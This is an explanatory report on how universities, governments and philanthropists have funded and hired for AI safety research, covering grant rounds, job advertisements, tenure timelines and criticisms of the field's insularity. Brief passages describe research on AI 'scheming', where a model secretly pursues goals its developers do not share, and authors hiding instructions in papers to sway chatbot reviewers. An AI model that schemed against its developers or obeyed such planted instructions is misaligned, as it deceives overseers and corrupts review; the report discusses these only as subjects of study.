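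Eight of the grant recipients made their names in fields other than AI safety. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economic theorists, and Eva Silverstein of Stanford is a theoretical physicist. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, three more Stanford professors won grants: Benjamin Van Roy, who works on reinforcement learning; Ramesh Johari, who studies online markets; and John Duchi, a statistician. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, announced awards to the statisticians Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang.

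The other four had been more involved in safety research. The three ELLIS researchers, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, already studied how attackers can manipulate language models. Surya Ganguli, Silverstein's research partner at Stanford, is best known for work on the theory of neural networks, but he received philanthropic money for alignment research in 2022.

Not everyone from another field was new to alignment. Van Roy, for instance, had already published on training language models from human feedback. Bergemann, Morris and Silverstein look like the clearest newcomers. The twelve are not a fair sample, because AISI picked three projects to illustrate the range of its portfolio, and universities like to advertise their best-known professors. Still, at least some of the money went to established academics who didn't need a new field.

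Their plans vary widely. Bergemann and Morris want to apply the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems, including to the question of what a system should remember and forget about its users. Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system "that poses catastrophic risk", in the words of a Stanford department's news page. Five years earlier, Hendrycks had left such language out of his research programme because he thought academics wouldn't accept it.

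The advisers are also eminent. They include Bengio; Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at Berkeley; and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon. Another adviser, Andrea Lincoln, is an assistant professor who works on the theory of computation. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) presented her appointment as good news for her department. A press release takes little effort, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the department wasn't embarrassed by the appointment.

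### The round that didn't happen

When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. It still expected this in March, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August, AISI said on its website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI gave no reason there. The simplest explanation is that it had spent the money. AISI said the first round used all £27 million, including the £12 million that partners had added since the launch. If that is the reason, AISI may have funded more good proposals at once instead of holding some money back, which is defensible.

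A single large funding round can attract academics to a subject, but they need regular rounds to build a career in it. The ELLIS grant lasts two years, which is too short for a doctorate. An assistant professor who moves into alignment needs a second grant, and probably a third, before her university considers her for tenure. The 740 or so unsuccessful applicants also could not resubmit an improved proposal to the scheme that summer.

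### Other programmes

Philanthropists paid academics to work on alignment before governments did so on any significant scale. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records $16.6 million in grants in April 2022, while Open Philanthropy, which advised on the grants, gives a total of $15.7 million. The grants came a year before the pause letter, so they cannot have been a response to the statements. The recipients included Ganguli, Samuel Bowman at New York University and professors at Princeton, Toronto and Cornell.

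The first American government programme dedicated to AI safety research predated the Bletchley summit. The NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023 to fund research on guaranteeing that systems built with machine learning behave safely, and Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures paid part of the cost. The NSF announced the first $10.9 million of awards that autumn, around the time of the summit, which made the programme look more like a reaction to events than it was.

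| Programme | Who pays | Amount | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | State and philanthropic | About $20 million | Opened February 2023; last deadline January 2024 |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | State | £59 million | Began in 2024; still open to bids in September 2026 |
| Systemic Safety Grants (UK) | State | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Announced May 2024; closed |
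| Challenge Fund (UK) | State | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Opened March 2025 |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | State, corporate and philanthropic | £27 million for 60 projects | Opened July 2025; no second round in 2026 |
| Canada's share of the Alignment Project | State | C$1 million for four projects | Awarded February 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropic | $10 million for 27 projects | Awarded February 2025 |
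| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropic | About $40 million planned | Applications closed April 2025 |

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, called for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. It planned to spend more than the Alignment Project's total funding. Schmidt Sciences, the science charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, made awards averaging about $370,000.

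Safeguarded AI is a programme run by ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious and risky research. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and on formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification. Both are established academic subjects, so mathematicians can accept the funding without having to justify the work to their colleagues.

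AISI's other schemes are the Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes the Systemic Safety Grants as seed money for protecting the infrastructure and services that increasingly depend on AI, so much of this research is about society's resilience rather than alignment. Applicants to the Challenge Fund had to propose work that would not happen otherwise. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, winners are normally paid monthly in arrears if they meet their milestones. This arrangement is closer to a contract than to the NSF grants American professors are used to.

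Canada's contribution is small. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, says each project receives up to C$165,000 a year, enough for perhaps one or two junior researchers. The money comes through the research programme of Canada's safety institute.

Companies also fund some academic work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading AI developers, reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Only part of this money reaches universities, because the grantees include Apollo Research, a specialist safety organisation, as well as the California Institute of Technology.

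Adding up the amounts in the table would be misleading, because the table leaves out what governments spend on their own institutes and mixes money already awarded with money that funders only planned to spend. Even the biggest programmes could support only a few hundred researchers for a few years, which is a lot compared with 2015 but very little compared with the tens of thousands of people who publish in AI.

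### Does a department care who pays?

Universities have reasons to prefer NSF grants to foundation grants, even though a dollar from either buys the same amount of a student's time. The NSF pays higher overheads, a percentage on top of the research costs that goes towards buildings and administration. Its rate at big American research universities is often above 50%, while foundations commonly pay 10% or 15%. On $500,000 of research costs, the university would receive roughly $200,000 more from the NSF.

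Government grants are also better evidence of academic approval than foundation grants. The NSF asks panels of academics to review proposals, so a grant means that a professor's peers thought well of her plans. Foundation staff may make the decision themselves, and a sceptical colleague can say that the money came from people who already shared the professor's worry about AI. Philanthropists partly avoided this problem by helping to fund the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, whose winners could list their awards as NSF grants.

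The advantage shouldn't be exaggerated. Nobody appears to have compared how departments treat government and private money for AI safety. Private fellowships such as the Sloan are among the most prestigious awards a young scientist can win, so private money has no stigma in general. Departments also readily advertised the Alignment Project, which combines public, corporate and philanthropic money. Stanford reported in its announcement that 60 grants were awarded from more than 800 proposals, as a university would for any competitive prize.

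The gap between government and foundation overhead rates also depends on politics. In May 2025 the NSF tried to cap the overhead rate it pays universities at 15%, about what many foundations pay, but a federal court blocked the cap.

### Safety becomes security

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the change reflected a focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government added that the institute wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech.

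The AI Security Institute's new name mattered less to researchers worried about losing control of AI than they might have feared. The institute launched the Alignment Project five months after the change, and in October 2026 it still said on its homepage that governments should help make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". Researchers studying discrimination had more to lose, because the government had explicitly ruled out their subject.

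In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Wired reported in March that new instructions to scientists working with the American AI safety institute no longer mentioned "AI safety" among the skills the institute wanted. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

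But the administration still supported the research itself. In July 2025, a week before the Alignment Project's launch, the White House published an AI plan that called for investment in interpretability, control and robustness, three of the main topics in technical AI safety. American professors could continue much the same work if they were careful about what they called it.

The summits also dropped "safety" from their names. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit a year later. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The international network of safety institutes removed "safety" from its name in December 2025.

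General cuts to science may have been a bigger threat to American academics than any of the new names. The NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants in 2025, many of them for work on diversity or misinformation, and the White House proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut, but professors deciding in 2025 whether to take on a student for six years couldn't have known it would.

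This makes official recognition an unreliable basis for a career. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2024 hoping to work at the American safety institute would have seen it renamed within about a year. Support from Turing Award winners can also fade, but it usually doesn't depend on elections.

### New York steps in

In January 2026, as the federal government backed away from the word "safety," New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) lists $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from SUNY.

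Hochul formally launched the centre on 10 November 2026, now as a statewide network of more than 80 scientists who will test the most advanced models independently of the companies that make them. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," she said (*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, 2026). She also criticised the Trump administration for doing too little about AI's dangers, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

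The centre has two interim directors. Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's executive vice-president for research, is a prominent computer scientist who once ran the NSF's computing division. Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, is an expert on programming languages. Both can influence what their universities value, though neither built a reputation on AI safety. Columbia's student newspaper covered the appointment in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director* (Keswani, 2026) and described the centre simply as an "AI safety research center".

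The centre's 80 scientists will stay at their own universities, so it has not created 80 new posts. Shared equally, the $30 million gift would give each of them about $375,000, which is less than the cost of funding one doctoral student for four years. SUNY described its $25 million as capital investment, which usually means buildings and equipment. The state has promised further operating support, and members can use Empire AI, New York's $500 million shared computing project, which may be worth more to them than the cash.

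The centre's subject is also broad. Besides alignment, interpretability and formal verification, it covers privacy, hardware security and the use of AI in medicine and other sciences. Some of the 80 may have little to do with safety by any definition. The claim to be the first independent AI research centre at an American public university is also doubtful, because Stuart Russell founded one for safe AI at Berkeley in 2016.

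SUNY said in January that it would immediately begin a national search for the centre's leaders. Ten months later, the centre still had two interim directors with demanding jobs elsewhere. It may become a major employer of safety researchers, but it is too new for there to be any evidence of that. The most telling fact about it so far is that senior administrators at Columbia and Cornell were willing to be publicly associated with it while the federal government was avoiding the word "safety".

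### Conviction or relabelling?

More than 800 applications for alignment grants would have been hard to imagine in 2015, but the applicants had not necessarily come to worry about alignment. Academics are good at describing their existing work in terms that appeal to funders, and in the summer of 2025 they had good reasons to do so. An expression of interest was quick to write, awards went up to £1 million, and American researchers were eligible just as the NSF was cancelling grants.

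Some applicants hoped to reuse old material. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question about whether people rejected by AISI's other two funding schemes could resubmit the same application. But those people had already written proposals about AI safety or security, so this is evidence of persistence more than of relabelling other work as AI safety.

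Some of the funded projects could more easily have begun as something other than safety research. Silverstein and Ganguli will study a method for training neural networks that Silverstein had already developed with G. Bruno De Luca. The method behaves unusually predictably, and they plan to test whether this makes it easier to steer a model towards aligned solutions. But someone with a promising new training method would want to test it at scale even if they had never heard of alignment. It is harder to think of another funder's programme that Van Roy's model of catastrophic misalignment could originally have been meant for.

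Even these descriptions are weak evidence of anyone's motives. AISI's staff spent weeks helping shortlisted applicants connect their plans to its aims, so the final proposals partly reflect what AISI believes. This was a sensible way to turn an economist's idea into useful alignment research, but it makes it harder to tell how dangerous the economist thinks AI is.

A better test would follow the 41 shortlisted applicants who received no grant. They resemble the 60 winners in many ways, and AISI considered their ideas good enough to develop. If they publish on alignment over the next few years anyway, their interest was probably sincere. If they return to their old subjects, the money was their main motive, though some may be convinced that alignment matters but unable to pay a student to work on it.

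For a young field, it may not matter much whether professors who win these grants believe in alignment research or have only relabeled their work. People relabel their research only when the new label benefits them, which "alignment" would not have done for a statistician in 2015. A student hired on one of these grants will also work on alignment, whatever the professor believed when he applied. She will read the literature, meet others in the field and perhaps write her thesis on alignment, if he can fund her third year.

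## Faculty posts and tenure

A tenured professor can supervise students for thirty years and help decide whom the department hires next, whereas a two-year grant can pay for a student's first papers on alignment. Universities have hired researchers with an interest in AI safety since 2023, and some departments now list the subject when they advertise posts. These departments usually mean something closer to security or reliability than to the fear of losing control of AI. It is too early to know how most of those hired since 2023 will fare at tenure review.

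### What departments advertise for

A department usually needs its dean's permission to fill a post. A committee of professors then writes an advertisement and runs the search. The wording influences who applies and also matters when the committee disagrees about candidates. If the advertisement lists AI safety, a professor who supports a safety candidate doesn't have to explain why the subject belongs in the department.

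Binghamton University's job advertisement *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society*, for a post starting in September 2026, lists "AI Safety & Trustworthiness" first among five areas of interest. The phrase covers "adversarial AI, platform integrity, bot detection, and robust/secure AI systems". The other areas include online harassment, misinformation and bias. Someone who studies how to trick chatbots would fit this description well. The list isn't exhaustive, so someone who studies whether a model might deceive its developers could still apply, but the hiring committee seems mainly interested in social media.

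Other departments use different terms in their job advertisements. The University of Georgia has advertised for two assistant professors, one in AI security and one in system security. In November 2025, the University of Arizona's College of Information Science advertised for people who worked on AI-driven cybersecurity or on "trustworthiness, explainability, or fairness in AI" (*Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence (Tenure Track)*, 2025). The closest match to technical safety research is UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML*, which lists the interpretability and controllability of AI systems and "security, privacy and safety for AI". The Irvine post was equally open to people who design new computing architectures.

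A safety researcher could apply for any of these posts. The wording suits the kinds of safety research that conferences already accept in large numbers, such as interpretability and red-teaming, but a candidate who works on controlling a model that is trying to subvert its developers would probably have to describe her work as robustness or security.

The University of York advertised a permanent post in *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2025), with the safety of large language models as one of three priority areas. The lecturer would join a group long known for assessing the safety of complex computer systems. Applicants needed publications in both AI and safety analysis, so someone with only alignment papers would have struggled to qualify. York's centre for this work has been running since January 2018, so the university took the subject seriously before Geoffrey Hinton's public warnings about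 AI in 2023.

### Nobody seems to have counted the safety posts

A few advertisements can't show how common such posts are. Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who has classified advertisements for tenure-track computer science posts for more than a decade, provides the closest thing to a systematic count. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2024) found 865 posts at 423 institutions for the 2024 hiring season, 21% of them in AI. There appears to be no separate count for AI safety, and a post like Georgia's could be classified as either AI or security.

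Academic Jobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education* gives figures for 2026 that look like a later round of the same series, though the website doesn't identify the original report. Departments at 311 institutions advertised 588 posts, 29% of them in AI, data mining or machine learning. The article's claim that nearly half of the posts were in AI-related fields is true only if cybersecurity, at 21%, counts as AI.

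If the two sets of figures are comparable, AI's share rose by eight percentage points even though the number of AI posts fell slightly, from about 180 to about 170, because departments advertised about a third fewer posts overall. The number of existing faculty also fell. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025, and that the numbers of associate and full professors fell too, the first time in its data that all three had dropped at once. There were still 20% more assistant professors than in 2020, and departments planned to keep hiring. But a safety researcher looking for a post in 2026 faced a smaller market than one looking two years earlier.

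Researchers could fill the gap in the evidence fairly easily by having a language model sort old advertisements, much as Silva and Oduro did with conference papers, using one definition of safety throughout. The advertisements for the 2023 season would make a good baseline, because departments wrote most of them before any of the famous statements. CRA published a summary of Wills's count for that season, which covered 437 institutions. Even a good count would measure only what departments wanted, because a search in one area can end with a hire in another. Wills gives the same warning about the existing series.

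### Large AI drives with little safety in them

Several universities are hiring heavily in AI generally. Rice University announced in October 2026 that it would recruit 75 faculty members across disciplines. Newsroom America's *Rice University Launches Universitywide AI Initiative With 75 Faculty Hires* (2026) reports that Rice wants to become a global leader in "advanced computing and responsible AI", but doesn't mention any posts reserved for AI safety.

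Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) plans to hire more than 30 people over three years. WashU's *AI Faculty Cluster Hire* describes four themes, one of which is close to AI safety. That theme covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and is meant for people who can model how large numbers of agents behave together or study the laws and institutions needed to oversee them. The other themes are imaging, modelling the physical world, and what generative AI means for human values and the arts. Departments in Arts & Sciences had until 15 October 2026 to propose searches, so the number of posts for the AI agents theme won't be known for a while.

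Harvard's searches show unusually clearly how a university picks a subject. Its science departments were under a hiring freeze in March 2026 when the dean of science, David Johnston, told their chairs that a joint pitch was "our only opportunity" to get new positions in the next year. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reports that he proposed applying AI to new problems in science and noted that people higher up in the university were already keen on AI. He got permission for 5.5 searches. The advertisements for two statistics posts mention "trustworthy AI-enabled discovery", which presumably means reliable scientific results rather than human control of AI.

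Johnston was doing his job well, and applying AI to science is a reasonable goal. But his email shows that university leaders can be enthusiastic about AI without creating any posts in AI safety. Someone has to propose such a post, and a dean with one chance to make a pitch will choose the theme most likely to win.

The astronomer Avi Loeb objected to the plan, arguing that it is hard to base long-term appointments on a technology that changes so fast, and suggested waiting a few years. A department could make the same objection to hiring in safety, where much of the research is about models that companies will soon replace. It may be better to hire people who can change topics as the models change, but a committee can't easily judge that ability from a publication list.

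### The shortlist and the interview

A hiring committee may have hundreds of applications for one post. Few of its members will know a given candidate's subject well, so they rely on where the candidate has published, who wrote the references and whether the work would fit in the department. Because the main conferences are publishing more safety papers, safety researchers can compete on the same terms as candidates in computer vision.

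A candidate from an AI company or a nonprofit may have a harder time getting a faculty post, even if she is better known among safety researchers. Much of her work may consist of reports and forum posts, and some of it may never have been released, so a hiring committee can't give her credit for it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. Researchers there avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish.

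Student demand is probably the strongest argument for hiring a safety researcher to a faculty post. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally, told the publication Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of people worried about AI's dangers as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says that academia "is not hurting for students". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

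In 2015, a student who wanted to work on alignment couldn't find a supervisor. The situation is now almost the reverse, and a department with a dozen such students has a practical reason to hire someone who can supervise them. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made fun of these incentives in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

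AI safety's popularity with students doesn't guarantee respect from the professors who vote on appointments, some of whom may be more suspicious of a fashionable subject than an obscure one. But departments also need people to teach and supervise, so student demand could create posts in safety before most professors respect the research.

Grants also help, and universities have readily publicised safety money from private funders. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years for making AI agents safer and more reliable. USC Viterbi's *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors* (2026) promoted three engineers' safety research alongside their plans to make AI systems more efficient and easier to upgrade. That combination may be ideal for a hiring committee, because a candidate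 who can attract safety funding and also publish on efficiency has a second subject if safety goes out of fashion.

### Three professors

It can be hard to say whether a university has hired somebody "for safety", even when AI safety is the person's main subject, as it is for David Krueger. He entered the field to prevent human extinction. The University of Cambridge made him an assistant professor in 2021, when most of his colleagues still considered the subject fringe, and the University of Montreal hired him in 2024. His academic career therefore can't be a result of the 2023 statements.

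Zhijing Jin became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto in July 2025. The university's *Department of Computer Science welcomes its newest faculty members in 2024–2025* describes her field as causal methods for natural language processing, "with applications in AI Safety and AI for Science". Safety is one use of her research rather than its main subject, but its mention in a one-paragraph introduction is a small sign of change, because universities normally use that space for things they are proud of.

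Naomi Saphra has joined Boston University as an assistant professor, but her post may not count as an AI safety appointment. Her page on the university's website is headlined "Advancing Responsible AI", which would also describe the work of many AI ethics researchers. Interpretability is the largest topic in safety research by number of conference papers, though researchers can study it simply to understand how neural networks learn. Some of Saphra's best-known remarks about the safety community are jokes at its expense.

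Jin and Saphra seem typical of the people departments find easiest to hire. They have a recognised technical specialism, and safety is a good reason to be interested in it. A department can offer such a person a post without deciding whether it believes in AI catastrophe.

### Centres and temporary posts

A university can also support a subject by opening a research centre. Carnegie Mellon University, which has one of the world's leading computer science schools, now has a centre for Conceptual Research on Safe AI. According to the university's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI*, early safety work dealt either with the machines of its day, such as self-driving cars, or with abstract theories about systems that didn't exist. Chatbots then made it possible to run experiments on ideas like alignment. The centre's founders welcome this but fear that a field concerned only with present systems will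 miss later problems. They want to use what people have learned from current models to think about those problems in advance.

Theoretical safety research is a bold choice of subject for the Carnegie Mellon centre, because such work has almost vanished from the main conferences. Its students may find it harder to publish than nearby students who study ways to break chatbots. The only funder the centre thanks on its home page is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Another Carnegie Mellon lab, on the foundations of cooperative AI, received $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer as the named recipient. Carnegie Mellon's name gives both some standing, but outside donors have covered at least part of the cost.

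The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute studies technology and society, and AI safety has become one of its priorities. David Lie, a computer engineer, said in the university's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* that he wanted the institute and the university to be the main places in Canada, "and perhaps in the world", for research and discussion on AI safety. The university gave an AI safety expert and a cybersecurity expert five-year leading roles at the institute. SUNY's new centre at Binghamton likewise depends on people who already have university posts.

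Centres can pay researchers and bring them together, but departments usually decide who gets tenure. This may be why the words "AI safety" appear so readily in the titles of temporary jobs:

| University | Post | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Senior researcher in interpretability and AI safety | One year, perhaps two |
| Berkeley | Assistant research scientist in AI safety | One year |
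| York | Lecturer in AI safety | Permanent, after three years as a research fellow |

The University of Oxford (2026) advertised for a senior researcher in interpretability and AI safety, a post funded by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. UC Berkeley (2026) advertised for an assistant research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded, at a salary of $124,200 to $156,000. A gift from the Joan & Irwin Jacobs Foundation funds York's post. King's College London (2025) also advertised for a postdoctoral researcher in technical AI safety to work on monitoring language models' internal activity. An Open Philanthropy grant funds that post.

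Universities are willing to employ people explicitly to do AI safety research, at least when a donor pays. A tenured post is a much larger commitment because the university may have to pay the professor for decades after the donor stops paying.

### Why tenure can't yet answer the question

A safety researcher who comes up for tenure now has more potential referees than she would have had in 2015. Even if she has good conference papers and several grants, the outside letters could be hard to arrange, because universities usually avoid asking a candidate's former advisers and close collaborators. That can rule out many of the people who know her research best, since the field is small and its researchers work together and move between the same few organisations. Others may work at companies or nonprofits, and some universities give less weight to letters from people there.

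Tenure committees keep their files confidential, so outsiders rarely learn whether a candidate's subject helped or hurt. The larger obstacle to finding out is how long tenure decisions take. The dates below assume that a university decides six years after an assistant professor starts.

| Researcher | Starts the post | Tenure decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor hired well before ChatGPT | 2018 | 2024 |
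| Assistant professor hired the year after the statements | 2024 | 2030 |
| Zhijing Jin at Toronto | 2025 | 2031 |
| Whoever fills Binghamton's post as an assistant professor | 2026 | 2032 |
| Student who began a six-year doctorate in autumn 2023 and found a post at once | 2029 | 2035 |

Faculty who won tenure on schedule in 2024 or 2025 had started in about 2018 or 2019. They had done much of the work in their files before Hinton left Google, although the people who wrote their letters may have read it differently afterwards. The first sizeable group hired since the 2023 statements will come up for tenure around 2030. Whether they get it will also depend on what has happened to AI by then, which could matter more than what their referees remember about 2023.

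Universities can shorten the wait by hiring a senior researcher with tenure. Binghamton's advertisement, for instance, was open to associate professors, who have tenure at most American universities. If a well-known department gave tenure to someone from a safety nonprofit, that would be better evidence of the field's standing than many junior appointments.

The wait for tenure may also deter some of the researchers who care most about AI safety. Those who expect human-level AI within a few years have little reason to spend six years qualifying for a permanent job. Speaking to Transformer, Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described this attitude as "We can't be standing around writing." A shortage of such researchers among professors in 2030 would therefore not necessarily mean that universities had rejected them.

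### The charge of insularity

Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that by building their own system for training, funding and publishing, safety researchers have lost some of academia's checks and much of its credibility. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both Transformer and a large part of this system. That makes the criticism more persuasive, since Transformer had little to gain by making it.

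Many safety researchers publish on LessWrong or on the more selective Alignment Forum, where members must earn "significant trust" from existing members and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Discussion on both sites can be quick and detailed, but LessWrong also hosts posts on transhumanism and what Transformer calls techno-eugenics. An assistant professor who lists a forum post on her CV risks having her tenure committee look up the site. Krueger has warned LessWrong users that some established academics see them as being on "mount stupid", the point at which a person knows very little but feels certain.

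The field also has few funders. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI since January 2024, and donors with ties to effective altruism fund many of the programmes that train new researchers. FAR.AI's *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety* describes a grant programme for academics, funded with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, that considered only people nominated by trusted experts. FAR.AI said it restricted entry because it had limited capacity to evaluate proposals, and it planned to open the programme to everyone. But a nomination-only programme excludes professors who have good ideas but don't know the right people, and sceptical colleagues can dismiss its grants as favours among friends.

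A narrow group of funders can also push too many people towards the same topic. Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to the subject ignore mainstream academic work and rediscover existing methods. This complaint could seriously hurt a candidate if it appeared in a tenure letter, because what matters most there is whether the candidate has contributed something new.

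### Chimpanzees and scheming

The sharpest criticism concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Several teams had trained chimpanzees to use signs and reported having conversations with them. Herbert Terrace, one of the researchers, then studied films of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers and responding to their cues.

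Summerfield and colleagues say that researchers who study scheming face the same temptations to collect striking anecdotes, describe a model's behaviour in human terms and neglect the control experiment that would reveal a more mundane explanation. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they argue that people who worry about AI may be "naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of ‘rogue’ AI behaviours". They add that a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers that report such behaviour, which creates a constant risk of groupthink.

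Summerfield and colleagues' argument doesn't show that models never scheme. Overlooking a model that deceives its developers could be a disaster, which is far worse than the disappointment of finding that a chimpanzee can't use grammar, so it makes sense to investigate even weak signs. But the high stakes are also a reason to run the experiments properly. Summerfield and colleagues take the danger seriously and work for an institute that studies it, so they are hard to dismiss as hostile outsiders.

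The comparison between scheming research and ape-language research is a reason for young professors to be wary of studying scheming. The main conferences have accepted very few papers on the topic, so outside reviewers have checked relatively little of the research. If a tenure committee knows what happened in ape-language research, a candidate who studies scheming will need unusually careful experiments.

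### Is peer review worth the wait?

Safety researchers reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that this is "like three years in the rest of the world" at the frontier of AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, found it much easier to work with people he already knew than to vet strangers. If superintelligence may be only a few years away, saving that time could matter a great deal.

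Safety researchers also doubt that peer review is worth much. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and enough of them have used chatbots to do their reviewing that ICML added a long statement to its ethics page condemning the practice. ICML also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favorable reviews from chatbots. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI points out that by the time a conference meets, most people have already seen its big papers on Twitter. Researchers throughout machine learning post preprints for this reason, so safety researchers are not unusual in bypassing peer review.

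These are good reasons to publish a preprint first, but not to skip submitting the paper to a conference, and most machine-learning academics do both. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia usually gave him for avoiding conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were busy with other things and nobody wanted to. None of these reasons concerns the quality of reviewing, and the first is a fair description of insularity.

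The charge fits the older, nonprofit part of the field better than the people universities are now likely to hire. Most recent main-track safety papers have no detectable link to the field's organisations and funders. Their authors are mostly ordinary academics who submit to conferences because their careers depend on it. They may seldom read LessWrong, so a hiring committee that associates AI safety with that website could misjudge them.

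## Whether senior researchers changed their work

A tenured professor can change fields and be useful to the new one immediately, without the six-year wait for tenure that an assistant professor faces. A field with few senior people therefore has a lot to gain from converts, meaning tenured professors, or people of equal standing in industry, who built their reputations in other fields.

A few very prominent researchers have moved into AI safety since 2023. They say they moved mostly because of what AI can now do, not because of what famous colleagues said. Some of the best-known signers of the 2023 statements continued their previous work.

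### From a signature to a new job

"Moving into safety" can mean anything from a few minutes' effort to a change of career:

| Step | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a statement | A few minutes | Andrew Barto, reinforcement learning, May 2023 |
| Advising | Occasional meetings | Shafi Goldwasser, cryptography, July 2025 |
| Adding a safety project | A grant and perhaps a student or two | Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economics, February 2026 |
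| Making safety the main subject | Most of a research group's time | David Duvenaud, machine learning, from 2023 |
| Changing employer for it | Leaving a post, or taking leave from it | Yoshua Bengio, deep learning, June 2025 |

Many signers had little research left to redirect. Barto had retired long before 2023, and Hinton became the field's best-known advocate instead of returning to research. Others were still active, including David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He signed the extinction-risk statement and left DeepMind in early 2026 to start a company that aims to build superintelligence.

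In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The co-authors included Andrew Yao, another Turing laureate, and three Berkeley professors, Dawn Song, Pieter Abbeel and Trevor Darrell. Abbeel, best known for his work on robot learning, had co-written early alignment papers with Stuart Russell, so his concern was probably sincere, but in December 2025 Amazon put him in charge of its research on frontier models. Nobody seems to have checked whether the co-authors spend a third of their own budgets on safety.

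### People who had started earlier

Several researchers who seem to have moved into AI safety since 2023 were already working on it, or on something close to it. Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking other people's defences against attacks on AI models, co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021. He left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025, but his stated complaint was that DeepMind had made it too hard to publish security research. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist, signed the extinction-risk statement and then took charge of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, but she had worked with Russell since about 2016 on how machines could learn what people want.

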